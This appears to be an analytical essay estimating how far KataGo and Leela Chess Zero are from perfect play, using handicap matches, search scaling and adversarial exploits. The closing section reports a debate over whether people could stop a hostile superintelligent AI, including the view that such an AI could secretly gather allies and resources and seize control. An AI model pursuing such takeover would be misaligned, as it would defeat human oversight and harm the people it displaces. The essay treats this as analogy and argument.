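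The winning chance is also informative. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, model it as

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(α + x))),

where α is the player's lead, x is any bonus points and β is how sharply the result depends on them. For an engine that knew the game value exactly, β would be enormous, because half a point could turn a certain loss into a certain win. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) makes a similar point: a perfect network's winning chances would tend towards 0, 0.5 or 1. In 2020, a two-point change in komi moved KataGo's winning chance on the empty board by only about 12.5 percentage points, which corresponds to a β of about 0.25.

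### How much narrow margins prove

The margin between two engines depends on the difference between their errors. If each loses 20 points through errors in a game, they finish level, as two perfect players would. But random errors rarely cancel exactly, so the spread of results from game to game gives some information about how many errors the engines make.

The 2020 komi figure comes from the forum thread *Strength as error distribution*, where moha tried to use this spread to estimate the distance from perfect play. If one player's total loss follows a normal distribution, the figure implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Moha then assumed that the loss on a single move has a standard deviation equal to its average. Over 150 moves, the average loss is multiplied by 150, but the standard deviation is multiplied by only √150, or about 12. The average total loss is therefore about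 12 times its standard deviation of 4.4 points, which gives 53 points, or 3.8 stones.

The result depends heavily on the kind of errors. Suppose instead that a player errs with probability p on each of 150 moves and loses s points each time. The average loss is 150ps, with a standard deviation of s√(150p(1 − p)). The same spread of 4.4 points then gives very different distances:

| Kind of error | Average loss per game |
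|---|---|
| Two-point errors at random | 10 points |
| One-point errors at random | 23 points |
| Moha's assumption | 53 points |

If errors are random and each loses at least a point, narrow margins are fairly good evidence for Morse's view. However, in a thread debating engine progress with moha, Wu (lightvector) pointed out that small errors in Go may not behave like random ones. In some endgames, four quarter-point errors always add up to exactly one point. A player could lose many points this way with little variation between games.

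Shared errors are a more serious problem, as they are in chess. A move that both copies of KataGo overlook doesn't affect the margin between them, but a perfect player would find it and gain points.

Reviewing one engine's games with another only partly solves this. Gennan, a contributor to moha's thread, had KataGo analyse a self-play game by AlphaGo Zero and counted about 100 points of errors, when he had expected about ten. Much of the difference may come from KataGo's own mistakes and changing evaluations. An engine of similar strength can't measure these errors reliably, for the same reason that Rybka couldn't reliably measure the errors of strong chess players.

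### A test against exact answers

*Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) avoided this problem by using endgame puzzles that a program can solve exactly. The program splits the board into independent areas, solves each one and combines the results. The puzzles include 22 difficult ones from a book by the mathematicians Berlekamp and Wolfe. White can win each of these 22 by half a point with perfect play.

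With a strong 18-block network and 100 visits (essentially playouts) per move, KataGo found a winning move in 74% of these 22 puzzles. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the success rate first rose, then fell. In one puzzle, almost all the later visits went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move with a small search but no longer chose it with a larger one.

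KataGo did better in matches that started from easier positions, reached by perfect play in nine puzzles. With 500 visits per move, it kept 90.8% of the wins against the solver. Its mistakes often involved long corridors of similar value, where it tended to choose a simple capture worth slightly less.

Two copies of KataGo could both make these mistakes in an ordinary game, and longer thinking wouldn't reliably remove them. But the puzzles are much harder than most endgames, and a one-point mistake can be enough to turn a half-point win into a loss. The results show that KataGo's endgame isn't perfect, but its total loss could still be only a few points per game.

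KataGo's analysis of 9×9 Go also suggests that the engine can still improve. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that the standard network kept finding refutations of its own 9×9 play, so he spent months training a special one. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that, after further analysis, most of the opening lines considered draws have stayed draws, while the evaluations of some side variations have changed a lot. If the full board is similar, KataGo's usual openings may be close to perfect even though it misjudges many positions outside them.

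### What more search adds

KataGo plays better when it searches longer, so the points a longer-searching copy gains against the original give a rough minimum for how far the original is from perfect play. In April 2020, Friday9i, another contributor to moha's thread, matched copies against each other, with one side getting four times as many visits, and looked for the komi at which each side won half the games.

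| Visits of the two copies | Advantage of the stronger copy |
|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 20.7 points |
| 160 and 40 | 18.6 points |
| 640 and 160 | 12.1 points |
| 2,500 and 640 | 11.3 points |
| 10,000 and 2,500 | 11.2 points |
| 40,000 and 10,000 | 9.8 points |
| 160,000 and 40,000 | 9.0 points |

The last figure comes from only 100 games and could be off by 1.5 points. Friday9i also checked whether the gains add up and found that two successive doublings of search were worth about as much as one quadrupling, within the noise.

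The last two rows together put KataGo at 10,000 visits almost 19 points behind the copy with 160,000. So if these gains carried over to a perfect opponent, the KataGo of 2020 was more than a stone from perfection. How much more depends on how the gains continue:

| Gains from each further quadrupling | Distance from perfection at 10,000 visits |
|---|---|
| None | 19 points |
| Each 30% smaller than the last | 40 points |
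| Each 1.1 points smaller than the last | 51 points |
| Each 13% smaller than the last | 79 points |
| Each 10% smaller than the last | 100 points |

The last two measured declines averaged 1.1 points, or 10%. Friday9i's own estimate was 40 to 80 points, which he described as three to five stones. He subtracted half a stone to account for a newer network that was already available.

The gains from extra search look much steadier when measured in Elo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found that KataGo's rating rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its visits. The gain averaged about 240 points per doubling between 8 and 512 playouts. According to KataGo's training site in 2026, doubling an engine's speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 points.

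The two measurements are consistent because a point on the board is worth more Elo between stronger players, so Elo gains can stay the same while the gains in points shrink towards zero. In 2020, passing on the first move lowered KataGo's estimate of Black's winning chance from 44% to 6.2%. That is a loss of 430 Elo for about 14 points on the board, or 31 Elo per point. In Friday9i's matches around 640 visits, each doubling of visits gained about 6 points, or about 190 Elo at that rate.

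Newer networks have also improved on older ones. According to the training site, the first 28-block network, released in May 2024, should beat the 18-block series even with equal time, although it runs more slowly. A 40-block network released in April 2026 became the site's strongest confidently rated network. *modeling elo ratings for katago 18b and 28b networks* (2024) predicts results between the 18-block and 28-block series from the logarithm of each side's visits. This method assumes that every doubling of visits brings the same gain, so it can't show whether the gain is shrinking.

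Morse's estimate and Friday9i's were made six years apart, so both could be right. If KataGo was 40 points from perfection in 2020 and is 14 points away now, its networks have gained 26 points at equal visits. Six years of training could plausibly have produced that gain, but according to the training site, its ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only each other. Repeating Friday9i's matches with a 2026 network would be a better test than those ratings. If quadrupling the search still gained 9 points, KataGo would probably be more than a stone from perfection.

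### Losing to weak opponents

The 2022 adversarial study also showed that superhuman engines could lose to opponents that were bad at ordinary Go. Researchers trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, and Husna and Müller report that it won over 99% of games against KataGo without search and over 97% against KataGo with some search.

The best-known attack uses a group of stones that forms a loop. Go players judge whether a group is safe partly by its eyes, the enclosed empty points that an opponent can't fill. Under a common rule, an eye is false if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail for a loop, where two apparently false eyes can keep the whole group alive. Wu thinks KataGo misjudged which group would survive because it was trained on too few loops and applied patterns that work for ordinary groups.

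KataGo's developers responded by adding many such positions to the training data. The researchers then developed a new attack on the retrained engine, described in FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*. It uses the rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing at a critical moment. In one game KataGo's estimated winning chance reached 98% by move 24, and the adversary still won. This attack doesn't work when KataGo searches many positions.

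According to Wu, by March 2026 KataGo correctly evaluated the vast majority of the loop positions it used to get wrong. He considers the underlying problem unsolved, because capturing races have too many variations to cover with examples and the network can still get some rare combination wrong. People can often learn the idea from a few examples.

These losses are very informative about KataGo's worst case. Regan calls a player top-class if it scores at least 25% against everyone, and in 2022 KataGo was far from that. A score of 3% corresponds to a deficit of about 600 Elo points. Yet the same study estimated that KataGo with 512 playouts would be rated 4500 on the Go Ratings scale, over 600 points above the best human.

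The losses have little effect on estimates of average play. Suppose a blind spot loses KataGo 100 points but comes up in only one ordinary game in a thousand. KataGo then loses an average of a tenth of a point per game to it, while an opponent who can produce it every time gains 100. Morse's estimate concerns a perfect player who doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses. That player would punish KataGo for misjudging a loop if one appeared, but would have no reason to build one.

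### Adding the two parts

In the 2026 match, Shin won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which is worth one and a half moves. If that handicap makes them roughly even, and a perfect player is one move better than KataGo, Shin would need two and a half extra moves against a perfect player. That is a traditional three-stone handicap, worth 35 points in antti's table. If KataGo is instead about 7 points from perfect play, which is Morse's lower figure, the total is 28 or 29 points.

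Most of the professionals' old guesses also came to three stones, and a contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* remembered Shin giving the same figure. The agreement is encouraging, but both parts of the sum are uncertain. Adding Friday9i's 40 to 80 points to Shin's two stones would give about 60 to 100 points, or between four and a half and seven full stones. That would be hard to reconcile with the old guesses, though its two parts rely on different engines, one from 2020 and one from 2026.

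Shin's win against KataGo with a two-stone handicap is a good reason to discount distances measured between copies of the same engine. KataGo's estimated rating in 2022 was 4500, about 650 points above Shin's 3850. By moha's figures, a stone is worth about 430 Elo points between engines and perhaps 290 between top professionals, so the lead was worth roughly one and a half to two stones. The match engine had a later network and almost certainly searched more than 512 playouts in its 20 seconds. If it searched just 16 times as many, those four doublings, at 200 Elo each, would add another two or three stones to the handicap Shin should have needed.

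Luck or Shin's preparation may explain part of this, but DeepMind's warning about AlphaGo's three stones probably applies here too. A perfect player who wasn't looking for KataGo's particular mistakes might also gain less from them than a copy of KataGo that searches deeper, which favours Morse's estimate over Friday9i's.

### Why the stones may not add up

The two parts can be added only if both refer to KataGo at the same strength. Morse's estimate is for KataGo in general, while Shin faced a version that couldn't calculate during his turns. Without that restriction, it would have had almost six times as long to calculate in the second game. At the rate Friday9i measured for large searches, that much extra time is worth about 12 points between copies of KataGo. The gain against Shin would probably be smaller, but the sum leaves out any points KataGo lost because of the restriction, unless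 Morse's estimate already allows for them.

Handicap settings can matter just as much. In moha's thread, Wu estimated that the way two engines were trained for handicap games could shift their results at three stones by 400 to 700 Elo points without changing their strength in even games. At 430 points per stone, this is about one to one and a half stones. Gennan put the shift at only about half a stone, because he assumed that each stone was worth more Elo near the top. The organisers had apparently left KataGo's handicap mode off in the match, so the handicap needed for an even contest could be larger with it on.

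Shin's own play also depended on his lead. In the third game, KataGo reduced it by only 7 points. Morse notes that, taken literally, this would make Shin almost KataGo's equal if he moved first without giving komi, which Morse doesn't believe. With a smaller lead, Shin would have had to fight more, and he would probably have lost more points in those fights. With three stones, he could have played even more safely. Because the number of points he loses varies with his lead, one can't simply add it to the number KataGo loses.

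The stronger side's style matters for the same reason. Friday9i's gains added up in games between copies of one engine, but Shin, KataGo and a perfect player may each make or punish different mistakes. A perfect player who maximises the score against best replies might gain 14 points against KataGo but be no better than KataGo at luring Shin into a difficult fight. It might then be able to give Shin a handicap of less than three stones. A player who knew which positions Shin misjudges and exploited them could give him a larger handicap.

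## How the headroom limits the handicap that can be overcome

The distance between a champion and perfect play should limit the head start that anyone can give the champion. The argument runs as follows:

1. A handicap moves the game value in the weaker player's favour.
2. The stronger player can win only if the weaker player's mistakes cost more than the handicap is worth.
3. A champion's mistakes cost only a limited amount in any game, whoever the opponent is.
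4. Beyond some handicap, therefore, no opponent can beat a champion.

In Go, the first two steps follow almost directly from the definitions of a game value and a mistake. The claim that a champion's mistakes are limited is about people, and the rules don't guarantee it. A beginner with nine stones, for example, starts more than 120 points ahead and can still lose to a professional.

There is certainly a limit to the handicap that can be overcome in chess, because a player with only a king can't give checkmate and so can't win however badly the opponent plays. A smaller handicap would be enough for a champion to avoid losing to a perfect player, and the important question is how much smaller.

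### Counting the points lost in Go

In Go, the value in points before the first move is the starting lead, and the value at the end is the final score. Adding up the points that mistakes lose in between gives, from the weaker player's side,

final margin = starting lead − points lost by the weaker player + points lost by the stronger player.

Suppose Black starts 35 points ahead, loses 40 points through mistakes and gains 3 from White's mistakes. Black then finishes 2 points behind. If White plays perfectly, Black gains nothing, and wins whenever the starting lead is larger than the points Black loses through mistakes.

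KataGo failed to overcome its handicap in two games against Shin Jinseo. By Morse's estimate, Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so his lead shrank by 14 points and by 7. If the starting lead was about 21 points, as antti's corrected figures suggest, it shrank by 16.5 and 9.5.

These are net losses. They equal Shin's losses minus KataGo's, so his own mistakes may have cost more:

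| Points KataGo lost in the game | Points Shin lost in game 2 | Points Shin lost in game 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 | 21 | 14 |
| 14 | 28 | 21 |

Morse's two figures for KataGo's distance from perfect play are roughly 7 and 14 points. He doesn't say how many points KataGo lost in these games, and it may have lost more than usual because it had little time to search.

The figures from the two wins also exclude Shin's worst game, the first, which he resigned. It has no final score, but if he was really losing when he resigned, he had lost more than 18.5 points net from the starting position. Counting that game as an 18.5-point loss gives an average loss of just over 13 points per game for the match, and the true average was probably higher.

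Morse told Lantz that none of Shin's moves in the third game was clearly incorrect, since he was mostly giving up points to simplify the position. Points given up on purpose still count as lost, but giving them up may prevent a much larger loss later, and a player with a bigger lead can safely give up more. A champion with five handicap stones might therefore lose more points than a champion with two and still be in less danger of losing the game.

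As with the professionals' bets, a safe handicap also has to allow for bad games. Even a champion can have a disastrous day, so "no opponent can win" means only that a win would be very rare.

The form of the head start also matters. A contributor to *How much stronger can AI be?* objected to treating handicap stones as a rough version of komi, because the stones test how well Black can attack. Komi points are safe from the first move, whereas a stone is worth its 14 points only if Black uses it well. A champion who uses the stones timidly can therefore lose part of the lead without making any obvious mistake.

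### Mistakes depend on the opponent

The number of mistakes a champion makes depends partly on the opponent, who influences how difficult the positions are. A player who exploits a weaker opponent accepts larger losses from their own moves in order to increase the opponent's losses by more, and may therefore overcome a larger handicap than a perfect player could.

One reader in the Go discussion imagined a program that uses a database of human games to choose its tricks. Another considered this cheating and wouldn't count it when measuring how strong humans are. Excluding such a program is reasonable when measuring headroom, but a limit on what any opponent can do must apply to that program too.

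Strong engines don't automatically play well from behind. If an engine maximizes only its chance of winning, then when it is far behind it estimates almost the same tiny chance after every move, so it can't easily distinguish a good move from one that loses points. Morandin and colleagues addressed this in their 9×9 Go program SAI by adding imaginary bonus points. When SAI is ten points behind, its strongest setting evaluates moves as if it had ten extra points. The game is then evaluated as even, and each point again affects the estimated chance of winning. With this change, SAI could recover from very large deficits against weaker opponents.

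In a reply to the handicap chess essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, David Wu explains that KataGo's handicap training gives one side up to eight times as many playouts as the other. Both sides use the same neural network, so if a trick works too well, the weaker side learns to avoid it. KataGo therefore learns general ways to use a search advantage rather than ways to exploit the particular mistakes of human professionals. Wu calls the amount of such training relatively minor, so KataGo's handicap results probably understate what an engine could do against Shin.

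### Chess engines trained to play a piece down

Developers have gone much further in chess, where they have trained versions of Leela Chess Zero to start without a knight, a rook or a queen. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they took an existing network and trained it further on games at knight odds. Its opponent was an engine that imitated strong human players, so the network could learn which positions such players handle badly.

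The resulting style looks strange. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and choosing pawn structures that people rarely study. An equally strong opponent would probably punish these moves. But a human with an extra piece usually wants to exchange everything else and win a simple endgame, so avoiding exchanges is worthwhile even when it makes Leela's position objectively somewhat worse.

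This training seems to make a large difference. At knight odds, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move, the trained Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. At the same odds and time limit, the engine Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten against three grandmasters. Leela scored 83% and Komodo 33%, a difference of about 400 rating points. According to *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, Komodo's opponents were Ben Finegold, Eugene Perelshteyn and Anthony Wirig, each of whom scored 67%.

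The comparison is rough because the engines and opponents were different. Lenderman also reportedly began to play too fast after ten games. But Komodo was far stronger than any human at normal chess, and it still could not overcome a knight handicap. Smerdon describes an earlier match against Komodo in *Knight Slays Dragon*. He lost the first game badly after blundering back the extra piece in the opening, but won the match convincingly.

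Leela has since done well against much stronger players in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes:

| Handicap | Time limit | Human opponent | Games | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Players in the world top 50 | 80 | 4% |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | 16 | 12.5% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Players in the world top 50 | 59 | 25% |
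| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 | 32% |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | Jeffery Xiong | 34 | 59% |

Kaufman reports the knight-odds results in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) and Nakamura's rook-odds result in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura also had the first move in eight of the rook-odds games. The other rook-odds results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

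Xiong's result is the newest and comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Leela started without its queen, and its opponent without a knight. The organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. Grandmasters and international masters (the next title down) played more than 400 games at the time limit in the table, and only Xiong won more games than he lost. The runner-up lost 32–25. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and players often failed to win endgames in which they were still a piece ahead.

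Top-50 players score far better with an extra rook than with an extra knight, so even in blitz there is a limit to how much they lose through mistakes. Leela can give such large handicaps partly because the players have only a few seconds for each decision.

Leela Chess Zero had more trouble overcoming a knight handicap in slower games. *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that the grandmaster Awonder Liang, playing with an extra knight, drew four games and lost six at three minutes plus two seconds per move. In four games at longer time limits, he won one and drew three. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin played eight games at knight odds under classical time limits, which give each player an hour or more. He won two, lost one and drew five, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela used only about 1 to 1.5 seconds per move,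 so it might have done better with a longer search.

At the tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2166, again in classical games. It won 18, drew eight and lost five. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, while some who lost had scored 90% to 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error by its opponent made the game close.

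From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that its engine would be evenly matched in classical games with a player rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Carlsen, rated 2804, is about 200 points above the knight-odds level, so he would score roughly 76% if rating differences predict handicap results as well as they predict normal ones. On that assumption, a knight is too large a handicap for today's best odds engine to overcome against the world's top player in a slow game, even though a rook isn't enough for most top players in blitz.

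That limit applies to current engines, and earlier limits have moved. About ten years ago, knight odds made a fair blitz match between the best engine and an ordinary grandmaster. In a message quoted in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, Kaufman writes that "there have to be limits to what is possible", but that the project keeps passing the supposed ones. His view supports the claim that a limit exists, but it is also a good reason not to infer that limit from any one engine's results.

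### Why a rating gap doesn't convert into material

It would be convenient to estimate the largest possible chess handicap by comparing two numbers, the champion's distance from perfect play in rating points and the rating value of a knight. But a knight has no fixed rating value. A passage by Kaufman, quoted by titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives pairs of players who would have a fair game if the stronger one gave a knight:

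| Player giving the knight | Player receiving it | Rating points a knight is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 1800 | 600 |
| 1800 | 1400 | 400 |
| 1400 | 1100 | 300 |
| 1100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman values a knight handicap at about 1,000 rating points when the player receiving it is around international master level. Between average eight-year-olds, it is worth perhaps 50. Children lose pieces so often that one extra knight rarely decides the game, while a master who gets a knight ahead usually stays ahead. Handicap stones in Go are also worth more rating points between stronger players.

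Suppose a knight is worth 1,000 points to a champion rated 2850. If perfect play is rated 3600, the gap is 750 points, and a perfect player couldn't give the champion a knight and still score evenly. If perfect play is rated 4000, the gap is 1,150 points, and a perfect player could give a knight with 150 points to spare. But a knight is probably worth more to the champion than to an international master. If its value keeps rising as fast as it does between the 1800 player and a master rated 2400, it reaches about 1,300 points at 2850, and a perfect player couldn't give a knight at either rating.

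These subtractions agree better with the Leela results than one might expect. In blitz at knight odds, the top-50 players' 4% score puts Leela about 550 points ahead of them. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that top players are around 600 points weaker in blitz than in classical games. A 2700 player would then play blitz like a 2100 player in a slow game, and adding Leela's 550-point lead puts it at 2650. This is close to the project's estimate of 2600 for a fair classical match at knight odds.

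The agreement still doesn't make the method reliable near perfect play. Ratings come from games that start level, where most of the stronger player's superiority doesn't show if the opponent can hold a draw. Two engines can be almost equal in those games but differ greatly in how well they set problems when they are a piece behind. Stockfish beats Leela in engine championships, but a reader of titotal's essay, rated about 2100 on Lichess, beat Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first try. The trained Leela, also playing without a rook, outscores top grandmasters in blitz. Engines near the ceiling of the rating scale may therefore still have a lot of room to improve at giving odds.

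Chess has only three game values (win, draw and loss), so they can't measure the size of a handicap. Starting a queen down is theoretically lost, and starting a knight down almost certainly is too, so a strict count of mistakes treats the two handicaps as equal. But a player with an extra queen can make many more inaccurate moves than a player with an extra knight before the theoretical result changes. Measuring that margin requires an informal unit such as the pawn.

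Even measured in pawns, the usual piece values (three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen) are misleading for pieces missing from the starting position. Estimates from Leela Chess Zero are about 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, where 1 is the value of removing the pawn in front of the king's bishop. A rook is worth less at the start because it stands in a corner and has little to do until later. When titotal, an amateur, had an extra rook, Stockfish had usually won back most of the advantage before that rook entered the game.

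### The same argument about AI

Some writers on AI have used handicap chess to discuss whether people could stop an AI far more intelligent than they are. The AI safety educator Robert Miles compared such a conflict to an amateur playing a grandmaster. In reply, titotal, whose self-estimated FIDE rating is about 1100, played Stockfish ten times with the advantage of an extra queen and lost only once. From this, titotal concludes that no intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources, so people who discovered a hostile AI early might be able to defeat it. But titotal concedes that the games are very weak evidence of how large the advantage would have to be, because the real world allows secrecy, new technology and betrayal.

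Readers on LessWrong replied that Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply with the best ones, so it doesn't set traps for an amateur. Leela's queen-odds version does, and it beats players much stronger than titotal, so the experiment found a limit of Stockfish rather than a general one. Others argued that intelligence stops helping early in tic-tac-toe, later in chess and much later in the real world, where an AI could also make allies and gather resources before anyone knew there was a conflict. One reader disagreed, arguing that events are so uncertain that even a much more intelligent side might have little advantage in a single contest. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish beats people without understanding every position better than they do, and that an AI could likewise win control of the future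 without being better at everything.
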